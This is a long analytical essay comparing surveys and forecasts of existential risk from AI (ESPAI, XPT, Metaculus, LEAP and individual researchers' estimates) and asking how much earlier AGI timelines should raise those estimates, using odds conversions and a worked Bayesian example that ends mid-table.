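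Both groups placed more than half of the century's risk after 2050, with 7 of 12 percentage points for the experts and 1.4 of 2.13 for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting the 2050 median from the 2100 median, and the median person for one deadline may not be the median person for the other. One would expect this result from the superforecasters, who thought advanced AI would arrive around 2060, but it is more surprising from the AI experts, who expected it around 2046.

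Nobody has repeated the XPT questions with the same participants. The closest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports forecasts that LEAP panelists made in May and June 2026. But LEAP has a different panel, so a difference from the XPT figures would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

The highest group estimate comes from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, agreed to share their survey answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They also expected AGI earlier than most, with a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

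The summit's 25% is five times ESPAI's 5%, but people go to such a summit because they are worried, and many have spent their careers on this risk, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2023. Without an earlier survey that asked the same community for the same estimate, the 25% can't be used to judge whether its members have become more or less worried. It is also uncertain how much their expectation of earlier AGI explains their higher estimate, since a person may expect both early AGI and disaster for the same reason, such as a belief that AI systems will soon improve themselves.

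A newer survey of AI researchers is even harder to compare with earlier ones. More than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The closest ESPAI question, from 2023, asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

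An increase from 35% to more than half would be a big change if the two surveys were comparable, but their questions and respondents differed. A preference for slowing down is also not an estimate of risk. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 2% chance may want to slow down because they consider that far too high, while another who thinks it has a 20% chance may oppose slowing down for fear that a less careful country would take the lead. The survey is a sign of concern in 2026, but it doesn't update the 5% estimate.

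### Dates and risks on one scale

Thirteen years and three percentage points are in different units, so the first change is not necessarily larger than the second. Two conversions make the comparison fairer.

The number of years left until AGI is a more useful measure than the calendar year. ESPAI's forecast of the time until HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. One year of that drop would have happened anyway, because more than a year passed between the surveys. Metaculus's forecast of the time until general AI fell by three-quarters, from about 35 years in spring 2022 to eight and a half in spring 2023.

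Changes in risk estimates are better measured in odds than in percentage points. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies a person's odds, and the same multiplication adds far fewer percentage points to a very low estimate than to one near 50%. Going from 3.06% to 6.16% multiplies the odds by 2.1. Evidence of the same strength would move someone from 50% to about 67%, which most people would call a major change of mind.

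| Source, 2022 to 2023 | Years until AGI | Risk estimate | Odds of the risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, extinction or disempowerment, median | 37 to 24 | 5% to 5% | 1.0 |
| ESPAI, extinction or disempowerment, mean | 37 to 24 | 15.7% to 16.2% | 1.04 |
| ESPAI, extremely bad outcome, mean | 37 to 24 | 14% to 9% | 0.6 |
| Metaculus, AI catastrophe, weighted | 35 to 8.5 | 3.06% to 6.16% | 2.1 |
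| Metaculus, near-extinction, weighted | 35 to 8.5 | 1.56% to 3.39% | 2.2 |

How far catastrophe estimates moved in ESPAI depends on the question. Estimates barely changed on the direct extinction question. On the question about long-run effects, the odds of an extremely bad outcome fell by about 40%, proportionally at least as much as the wait for HLMI. By this measure, the risk and the date moved by similar proportions, but the risk fell when most people would expect it to rise.

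On Metaculus, the forecast wait for AGI fell to a quarter of its earlier length, while the odds of catastrophe doubled. The date moved by the larger factor, but changes in years and odds can't be compared directly, and there is no reason to think that a wait one quarter as long should mean four times the risk.

The shift in the ESPAI date can also be expressed as a change in odds, which allows a direct comparison with the extinction estimates. The thirteen-year shift corresponds to a rise in the chance of HLMI by 2060 from 50% to about 56% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 to 1.5. The mean answer to the direct extinction question barely moved, but its margin of error allows for 2023 odds between about 0.8 and 1.3 times those of 2022. There is still a gap, but it is far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

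Odds are a good measure of how much people changed their minds, but percentage points are a better measure of how much the change matters. A rise of 3.1 points in the chance of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people adds about 25 million expected deaths. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety would care about those deaths whether forecasters had doubled a small estimate or slightly raised a large one.

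## What each risk question lets an earlier date change

ESPAI's risk medians did not move in 2023, while the weighted Metaculus forecasts doubled. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the questions. If a forecaster thinks AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, and she comes to expect it sooner, her answer to a risk question should change only if the wording makes the arrival date matter.

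The table shows her answers to four questions before and after she changes her mind. The numbers are illustrative. She puts the conditional risk at 6.7% throughout.

| What she has to estimate | Where forecasters meet this wording | Chance of AGI that counts | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if AGI exists at some point | ESPAI, long-run effects of HLMI | 100%, then 100% | 6.7%, then 6.7% |
| Risk with no deadline | ESPAI, two extinction questions | 90%, then 93% | 6.0%, then 6.2% |
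| Risk within about a century | ESPAI's 100-year version; XPT, LEAP and Ragnarök for 2100 | 75%, then 85% | 5.0%, then 5.7% |
| Risk by 2050 | XPT and LEAP | 35%, then 55% | 2.3%, then 3.7% |

### Questions that assume HLMI

Every ESPAI respondent answered the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to judge its impact on humanity "in the long run". Because this assumption sets the chance of arrival at 100%, a respondent who moves their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 has no reason to change this answer unless the date affects how dangerous HLMI would be.

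The answers have moved independently of the date. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date shifted by one year, but the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. In the next fourteen months the date shifted by thirteen years, and that median stayed at 10%. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% on the same question, so an earlier date alone cannot have caused the fall.

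The questions on explosive progress, whose medians also stayed the same from round to round, work similarly. Respondents estimated what would happen within two or thirty years after HLMI, so an earlier HLMI date moves the whole period earlier.

### Questions without a deadline

The two extinction questions that ESPAI used in both 2022 and 2023 have no date. Respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances", or human inability to control advanced AI, would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A disaster in 2300 counts as much as one in 2040, so only the chance that AGI ever arrives matters.

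The chance that AGI ever arrives has little room to rise. A researcher who already puts it at 90% can raise it by a factor of at most 1.11, which would take a 5% risk to about 5.6%. Only people who seriously doubted that AGI was possible could have raised it much more. The survey can't show how many of them there were, or whether news about AI changed their minds. The analysts fitted each person's HLMI forecast with a gamma curve, which always climbs to 100% in the end, so no fitted forecast leaves any chance that HLMI never arrives.

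All the ESPAI risk figures that can be compared between 2022 and 2023 come from these two questions and the one that assumes HLMI. To be consistent, a respondent who thinks the danger doesn't depend on the date should leave their answer to each question nearly unchanged.

### Questions with a deadline

ESPAI's third extinction question adds the words "within the next 100 years". An earlier AGI date can raise the answer to this question, because it moves some probability from after the deadline to before it. But most of the probability of AGI already fell within the century, so the hypothetical forecaster's answer rises only from 5.0% to 5.7%. Many people would write both as 5%. If most respondents round like this, the median will not move.

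The actual shift in ESPAI was probably smaller than hers. Adamczewski's curve for the 2023 answers rises by about half a percentage point a year on average in the second half of the century, so a thirteen-year shift adds about six points. An increase from 74% to 80% would raise a 5.0% risk to 5.4%.

Grace and colleagues first included the 100-year version in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. A deadline that far away made little difference. The mean answer was 1.8 percentage points lower than for the same question without a deadline, and the medians were equal. Different people answered the two versions, so a gap that small could be sampling error. If the gap is real, respondents placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within 100 years.

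An end-of-century answer can still change a lot for someone who used to think AGI unlikely. In the follow-up survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if it did arrive by 2070. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, more than half of the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI by 2100. If they raised the chance of AGI by 2070 to 60%, which is roughly what LEAP's experts now give for 2065, this part alone would be 0.6%. Their total would almost triple without AGI seeming any more dangerous to them. For the AI experts, who gave 20% and 6%, the same change would take a 2% forecast to at least 3.6%. (These are products of medians, and only 23 of the AI experts answered, so the results are rough.)

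The same survey points to a second effect of an earlier date, which is that it leaves more time for a disaster before the question's deadline. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200, so they evidently expected most of the danger to come more than thirty years after AGI. For someone with that view, moving AGI from 2070 to 2040 should raise the answer for 2100 even if the eventual risk is the same. The AI experts gave 6% and 7%, so for them this effect would be small.

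On Metaculus, Tamay put the deadline, "By 2100", in the parent Ragnarök question, which covers catastrophes from any cause. The AI question begins "If a global catastrophe occurs" and has no date of its own. A user who expects AGI sooner should therefore raise both answers.

Suppose the user answers 35% to both of Tamay's questions, as the community median has on each, which implies an AI risk of 12.25%. Raising that risk by the same proportion as in the century example gives 13.9%, which requires moving the first answer to about 36.6% and the second to about 38%. Someone who makes only the first change adds about a third of the increase to AI risk and unintentionally assigns the rest to wars, pandemics and other causes. Changes of two or three points are also easy to miss when different people forecast on each question.

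### Near deadlines

In the hypothetical example, the estimated risk by 2050 rises by a factor of 1.6 and the risk by 2100 by a factor of 1.1. Moving AGI forward by a decade or two makes it much more likely to arrive by 2050 but only slightly more likely to arrive by 2100. If forecasters believe the danger is the same whenever AGI arrives, their near-term risk estimates should have risen proportionally much more than their end-of-century ones.

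Two public statements on 9 September 2026 estimated the risk from AI over a decade or less. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was replying to a colleague who had resigned over safety. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans (quoted in Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these numbers a way of stating subjective beliefs and said he had no model that would make them precise or stable.

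Moving a timetable forward changes a risk estimate more when the deadline is near. Christiano puts the risk at 4% within one year and 15% within three. If the 11 points he adds for the second and third years are spread evenly, his two-year risk is about 9.5%, and his four-year risk at the same pace would be about 20%. Moving the whole timetable forward by a year would more than double his one-year figure, to about 9.5%, and raise his three-year figure by a third, to about 20%. An estimate for 2100 would hardly change.

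*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he described the one-year risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This doesn't necessarily mean his estimate had risen from the 4% he gave in September, because 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence would be about 30% (10% divided by a third). He gave no one-year chance of superintelligence in September, so if his risk estimate did rise, it's impossible to tell whether he came to expect superintelligence sooner or to think it more dangerous.

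Hubinger's figure, though, can't come from an early date alone. A forecaster's answer can't exceed her conditional risk, since the chance of AGI arriving in time is at most 100%. The hypothetical forecaster, whose conditional risk is 6.7%, would not reach 10% even if she expected AGI next week. Anyone who gives more than 10% for the next decade, and who thinks AI could kill everyone only after AGI, must put the conditional risk above 10%. That view is not unusual among researchers. In the 2023 ESPAI, 41% of those who answered the 100-year version gave at least 10%.

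The two men's estimates can't show that opinion in general moved, because each man speaks only for himself and neither was chosen at random. Both work on preventing this outcome, and their estimates became news partly because they were high.

People also tend to drop the deadline when they repeat such figures. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out that the forecast covers the next ten years. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from well-known people, all undated, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Some people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control as doom, while others count only extinction. An earlier AGI date gives a person little reason to change an undated estimate, so an unchanged estimate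 is weak evidence of what they think about timing.

### Data that could test the prediction

A proper test needs the same people to estimate the same risk by a near and a far deadline, both before and after their AGI dates moved. No published series does this. The XPT had the right deadlines (2030, 2050 and 2100), but it ran only once, in 2022. The Ragnarök series has only the 2100 deadline. ESPAI's only deadline is a century away, so earlier AGI dates should barely change its estimates, and a second set from the 2024 round would help little.

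LEAP comes closest. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute collected its panelists' estimates of an AI catastrophe for the same three deadlines, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Multiplied by |
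|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The 2030 figure rises most, as predicted. But the 2050 and 2100 figures rise by the same factor, while the prediction implies that the 2050 figure should rise more than the 2100 one. The comparison is also between two imagined worlds, not between a panelist's opinions in two different years.

Repeating the question in later years might not settle the matter either, because the scenarios already fix how fast AI progresses. A panelist who decides that rapid progress has become more likely has no reason to change the estimate for the rapid scenario. That shift would appear only in an overall estimate that weights the scenarios by their probabilities, so the institute would have to collect that too.

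The XPT forecasts can't serve as the missing earlier baseline, because they came from a different panel. The XPT experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 did not assume rapid progress, yet they were at least as high as those in LEAP's rapid scenario. The simplest explanation is that the XPT recruited more worried people.

Other near-term figures cover smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. That is far higher than LEAP's 1%, but the MIT experts could count $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, as catastrophic. LEAP panelists also forecast a disaster closer to that scale, which kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance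 by 2050 and, if it did happen by then, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The definition of catastrophe could therefore account for most of the gap.

Even good data would need careful interpretation, because "the next decade" moves forward with the calendar while "by 2050" is a fixed deadline. Someone who gives a next-decade risk estimate every year will usually give a rising figure as their expected AGI date gets closer, even if that date never changes. With a fixed deadline, each uneventful year leaves less time for the disaster to happen. A rise in Hubinger's or Christiano's figures over several years would therefore not, by itself, mean that they had moved their AGI dates.

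### Where wording is not enough

An earlier AGI date cannot account for the whole doubling on Metaculus. In spring 2022 the median user gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2057, and so at least a 50% chance by 2100. If the risk given AGI stayed the same, the AI risk by 2100 could double only if the chance of AGI by then rose from exactly 50% to 100%. A more realistic rise, from 70% to 95%, would take the June 2022 risk estimate of 3.06% to about 4.2%, well short of the 6.16% estimate in September 2023. An earlier date also leaves more time for a disaster after AGI, which could close some of the gap. The two estimates also combine forecasts differently and come from different groups of users. Still, Metaculus forecasters most likely came to think AGI was more dangerous as well as closer.

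The LEAP answers for 2100 have the same feature. The median panelist gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Timing alone could explain a fivefold difference in risk only if panelists thought that chance was at most 20% when progress is slow until 2030. So they must also think that rapid progress makes AI more dangerous, and many said so in their explanations.

The wording of ESPAI's questions explains its steady medians only if respondents think the arrival date doesn't affect the danger. Someone who believes that haste leaves too little time to make AI safe should give a higher risk after moving HLMI thirteen years closer, even on the question about the long run, because the earlier arrival would raise the conditional risk itself. If many respondents believed this, something else must have kept the medians steady, such as growing optimism about safety or a habit of answering 5%. However,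 respondents were divided on whether faster progress would be good or bad for humanity, so the earlier date may have led some to lower their estimates and others to raise them.

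## How much earlier arrival is thought to raise the danger

Someone who thinks AGI would be about as dangerous in 2035 as in 2060 has little reason to raise a risk estimate when the expected date moves. Checking whether forecasters think this requires separate risk estimates for early and late arrival, which few people have published. The three most useful sets come from Eli Lifland (in *Forecasting thread*, 2022), Metaculus users and the LEAP panel. All three put the risk higher for early AGI, but by very different amounts. The highest estimate from Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was less than one and a half times his lowest. The LEAP experts' estimate for rapid progress is five times their estimate for slow progress.

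### Why the date might matter

Early AGI is usually thought to be more dangerous because researchers would have had less time to make it safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a simple model of this for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human minds. Its author thinks that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the model, each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so it reaches zero after fifty years. The risk is 12% if superintelligence arrives in 2060 and 25% if it arrives in 2047, so a researcher who was certain of 2060 and then became certain of 2047 would have to roughly double their estimate. The author calls both the starting risk and the yearly reduction very uncertain.

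The paper supports this with a comparison to nuclear fusion. Engineers built hydrogen bombs in the 1950s, but no power station yet runs on controlled fusion. Similarly, a careful company has to make its AI aligned as well as powerful, so a careless competitor that skips alignment may well finish first in a race.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists in the LEAP survey of May and June 2026 agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. Christiano has a similar worry. He expects very rapid progress soon and therefore wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

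However, the number of years before AGI may matter less than the number of years researchers spend with systems that resemble it. Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and experiments on models unlike the first AGI may teach researchers little about it. The 2022 paper predicts that safety work will become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right techniques. Lifland adds that, under some assumptions, a longer wait for AGI could mean less time with strong systems.

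One way this could happen is through a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well. The 2022 paper lists it among the factors that could raise the risk. If companies spent twenty more years building data centres before someone found the missing idea, they could run the first AGI at an enormous scale almost at once, and researchers would get little time with weaker versions. If the idea came early, there would be less spare computing power and the transition might be slower.

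If AGI arrives early, more responsible people might also be in charge. Lifland worried that after a longer wait the leading developers might not care about alignment at all, which would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. There might also be more developers by then, and three companies can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. But Lifland thought a longer wait would probably bring more warning shots, accidents serious enough to alarm people without being irreversible. He guessed that a longer wait was, on balance, slightly better for coordination.

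### Lifland's estimates

Lifland posted his thread because he knew of no survey that asked how AI risk varies with the arrival date. His own overall estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI was about 50%. He divided the other 50% into three ways of succeeding:

- alignment turns out not to be very hard (10%)
- researchers solve it mostly by hard technical work (20%)
- researchers solve it with a lot of help from governance and coordination, which slow development down (20%).

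He thought the date hardly matters if alignment is easy and matters most if success depends on technical work. If success depends on coordination, he wasn't sure whether a later arrival helps or hurts. So only part of his hope depended on a late arrival, and he concluded that timing matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He turned this view into the estimates below, which appear alongside a set of Metaculus estimates and an illustrative set of earlier arrival chances.

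| AGI arrives | Risk, Lifland | Risk, Metaculus | Chance of arrival, Lifland | Chance of arrival, illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 50% | 8% | 30% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 55% | 28% | 28% | 40% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 50% | 16% | 25% | 18% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 15% | 38% | 12% |

Multiplying each of Lifland's risks by his chance of arrival and adding the results gives

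0.65% + 4.8% + 15.4% + 12.5% + 17.1% = 50.45%.

This agrees with his overall 50%, though he had that figure in mind when he chose the others.

The illustrative chances move the AGI date from about 2050 to 2035. With Lifland's risks unchanged, his total risk becomes 18% + 22% + 9% + 5.4% = 54.4%. This fifteen-year shift, slightly larger than the one in ESPAI, adds only four percentage points. Even if he became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2029, his total would be 60%.

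His dates have moved that far. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, every author forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is not quite AGI, but in 2022 he gave AGI itself only a 9% chance of arriving before 2030. His 2022 figures imply that his risk estimate should since have risen towards 60%. Public lists of such estimates now put his at about 35% to 40%. The lists give no date and may refer to a slightly different outcome, but if the figure is roughly right, something other than timing has lowered his estimate by more than timing raised it.

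### Metaculus users

Lifland's thread led to a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), where users' estimates depend much more on the arrival date. The question opened on 8 October 2022, and the figures in the table are from October 2025. Users put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives before 2030 and at 15% or 16% if it arrives after 2040. Weighting these risks by Lifland's probabilities for when AGI arrives gives a total risk of 22%, and weighting them by the illustrative probabilities, which favor earlier arrival, gives 31%.

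Neither total is a good guide to Metaculus users' overall view. In their other answers, they put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%, which is hard to reconcile with 22% unless many of them expect a permanent loss of control with few deaths. Different people probably answered the two questions. People who answered the 2022 question also get no reward for accuracy until it resolves in 2125. The change in risk from one period to the next is probably more informative than its level.

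That pattern could explain why Metaculus's weighted forecast doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. The earlier date alone could not explain the doubling if AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived. The next calculation uses the Metaculus risks instead. Its arrival chances are illustrative, but they match the median dates for general AI in spring 2022 (mid-2057) and spring 2023 (October 2031), and they are based on the same assumption that the chance of AGI by 2100 rose from 70% to 95%.

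| AGI arrives | Risk | Chance, spring 2022 | Chance, spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 15% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% | 29% | 15% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 15% | 16% | 7% |
| Later or never | not counted | 30% | 5% |
| **Total risk by 2100** | | **16.2%** | **33.8%** |

The total slightly more than doubles. The same proportional rise would take 3.06% to 6.4%, close to the 6.16% that forecasters reached. The inputs are too rough to expect so close a match, because the risk estimates come from a later date and partly from different users. Still, the match means that forecasters could have raised their estimate without learning anything new about how dangerous AI is. They may have believed all along that AGI would be more dangerous if it came soon, and then found out that it probably would.

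### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP panelists estimated risk under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, not by AGI's arrival date. This lets the Forecasting Research Institute partly isolate the risk that rapid progress adds. The median expert estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress.

A person who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and slow progress the remaining 90%, should put the risk at

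0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

If she then raises the chance of rapid progress to 30%, her answer becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. This multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 1.6, the same factor as in the Metaculus example that went from 22% to 31%. In Lifland's example the factor is less than 1.2. For a catastrophe by 2030, where the experts gave 0.08% and 1%, her answer would more than double, from 0.17% to 0.36%.

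This is a simplification, because LEAP also has a moderate scenario and averaging medians gives only an approximate result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides a check, since it also reports the experts' estimates when no scenario was specified. These were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, each between the slow and rapid figures, as expected.

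*Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, and 28% to choose the slow one. These are expected vote shares from an earlier wave, but treating them as rough probabilities leaves 49% for moderate progress. Producing the overall 5% risk by 2100 would then require a risk of about 4.4% under moderate progress, a plausible figure between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid. Moving 20 points of probability from moderate to rapid progress would add only 1.1 points to the total risk, compared with 1.6 for the same move from slow to rapid.

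Timing explains only part of the fivefold difference, because slow progress until 2030 also makes AGI less likely to arrive this century at all. It would probably still arrive by 2100 in many of those futures. If the chance of that is 70%, the experts' 2% implies a risk of about 3% if AGI comes late, compared with 10% if AI matches the best humans by 2030. On that assumption, the LEAP experts' forecasts imply that early AGI is roughly three times as dangerous as late AGI, almost the same ratio as between the highest and lowest Metaculus estimates.

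Panelists disagreed mostly about whether a disaster would be large enough to count as a catastrophe. Some expected rapid progress to make serious accidents more likely, but thought these smaller incidents would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The panel seems to expect rapid progress to raise the risk from AI but leave the risk from other causes about the same. In the rapid scenario the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, about five points of which came from causes other than AI. In the slow scenario the 2% from AI was roughly 30% of the total, which leaves four or five points for everything else. These estimates for other causes are approximate because they come from subtracting and dividing medians. The panel's view differs from the argument in the 2022 paper that aligned superintelligence would reduce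 the risks from engineered viruses and nuclear war, and that delay therefore has a downside.

Experts also expected faster progress to increase ordinary harm much less than the risk of catastrophe. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. That is an increase of about half, compared with a fivefold increase for catastrophe.

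AI models give similar answers when asked to forecast. The institute's dashboard combines the forecasts of four leading models, which first predict how well the best AI system will score on a capabilities index six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, their combined estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The models may be repeating the views in their training data, but the best of them now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

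### People who expect AGI sooner

Groups that expect AGI sooner also tend to report higher risk. An AI Digest survey analysed by Epoch AI is unusually easy to compare with ESPAI because both use the same definition of HLMI and the same wording for the worst outcome. Half of the survey's 421 forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the 2023 ESPAI, the HLMI date was 2047, and 38% of respondents gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance.

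Groups in LEAP answered the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. A few weeks later panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050.

| LEAP group | Eight-hour tasks (median year) | Major harm event by 2050 (median) | Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
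|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 62% | 58% |
| General public | 2037 | 35% | 42% |

The groups that expect faster progress also expect more harm and more benefit, so they seem to expect AI to have large effects of every kind. The superforecasters are the most optimistic group overall. The 70% is not a sign of general pessimism.

The link is weaker between individuals. Among the 59 people who shared their answers from the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the correlation between a person's expected AGI date and their risk estimate was −0.25. People with earlier dates reported somewhat higher risk, but the date accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. In a sample this small, this correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most attendees' dates were also within a few years of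 one another, which makes any effect of the date harder to see.

These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the date, because people who expect early AGI and people who expect late AGI differ in many other ways. The best evidence comes from the XPT, where AI experts expected advanced AI much sooner than superforecasters did. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'.

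Other groups' estimates differ even more, for reasons that have little to do with dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Timing alone could not explain a gap that large under either Lifland's estimates or those from Metaculus, whose highest figure is only a little over three times its lowest.

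Self-selection also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event with a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. The surveys were more than two years apart and the wording differed slightly, but people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

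### Why ESPAI showed no such pattern

If early AGI is more dangerous, ESPAI's risk estimates should have risen when its HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047. But its respondents shifted much less probability toward early arrival than Metaculus users did, so any rise in their risk estimates would have been small.

A rough calculation shows how small. Straight lines between the published dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI give approximate arrival chances for each period in both rounds, with about 58% by 2060 in the second:

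| HLMI arrives | Chance, 2022 round | Chance, 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 11% | 16% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 13% | 20% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 26% | 22% |
| 2060 or later | 50% | 42% |

With Lifland's risks, the total rises from 49.3% to 50.5%. With the Metaculus risks, it rises from 20.8% to 23.4%. A typical ESPAI respondent's estimate was 5%, which the same proportional increases would raise to 5.1% or 5.6%. The 2022 paper's model, in which the date matters most, would raise it by about a quarter, to a little over 6%.

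Rounding would hide a change that small, so we can't tell from the steady median whether respondents thought timing was irrelevant or agreed with the Metaculus users.

ESPAI's respondents were also divided over whether faster progress would be good for humanity, so some may have lowered their estimates while others raised them. But a researcher might prefer faster progress without thinking early HLMI is safer, for example because they want cures for diseases sooner and accept some extra risk.

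LEAP could help settle how much timing matters to forecasters. If the institute asks for risk estimates again, both with and without scenarios, it can check whether panelists who have come to think rapid progress more likely also raise their overall risk estimates by about as much as their own earlier answers imply. So far it has published one set of these estimates.

Timing therefore hardly mattered to Lifland's 2022 estimate, which earlier arrival could raise by ten points at most. Metaculus users and the LEAP experts, however, think early AGI is about three times as dangerous as late AGI, and the Metaculus risk forecast moved about as much as that belief implies. It's still unclear how much ESPAI respondents think timing matters, but timing can't explain why their mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell by five points. Even if they had all thought earlier HLMI was safer, by as large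 a margin as Metaculus users think it more dangerous, a shift in timing of this size would have lowered the mean by only a point or two.

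## Whether news about capability is news about alignment

An earlier AGI date can raise a risk estimate by leaving less time to prepare. New AI systems could also raise it more directly, by making alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) look harder. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave no evidence about how hard alignment is, a forecaster could move AGI from 2060 to 2047 and reasonably keep the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

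According to this explanation, both systems were much more likely to exist by spring 2023 if AGI is near than if it is far away. But they were about equally likely to exist whether alignment is easy or hard, since a company can build a fluent chatbot either way.

### One observation and two beliefs

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It multiplies the odds of the belief by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false:

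odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

If the ratio is 1, the belief should stay where it is, however striking the evidence.

Suppose that at the start of 2022 a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2045 and a 20% chance that alignment is so hard that developers would probably fail at it. She thinks a system as good as GPT-4 has a 60% chance of appearing by spring 2023 if AGI will arrive by 2045, and a 20% chance if it won't. She sees no connection between when AGI arrives and how hard alignment is, so for her such a system has the same 36% chance (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%) whether alignment is hard or easy.

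| Belief | Chance of GPT-4 if true | Chance of GPT-4 if false | Likelihood ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 60% | 20% | 3 | 40% | 67% |
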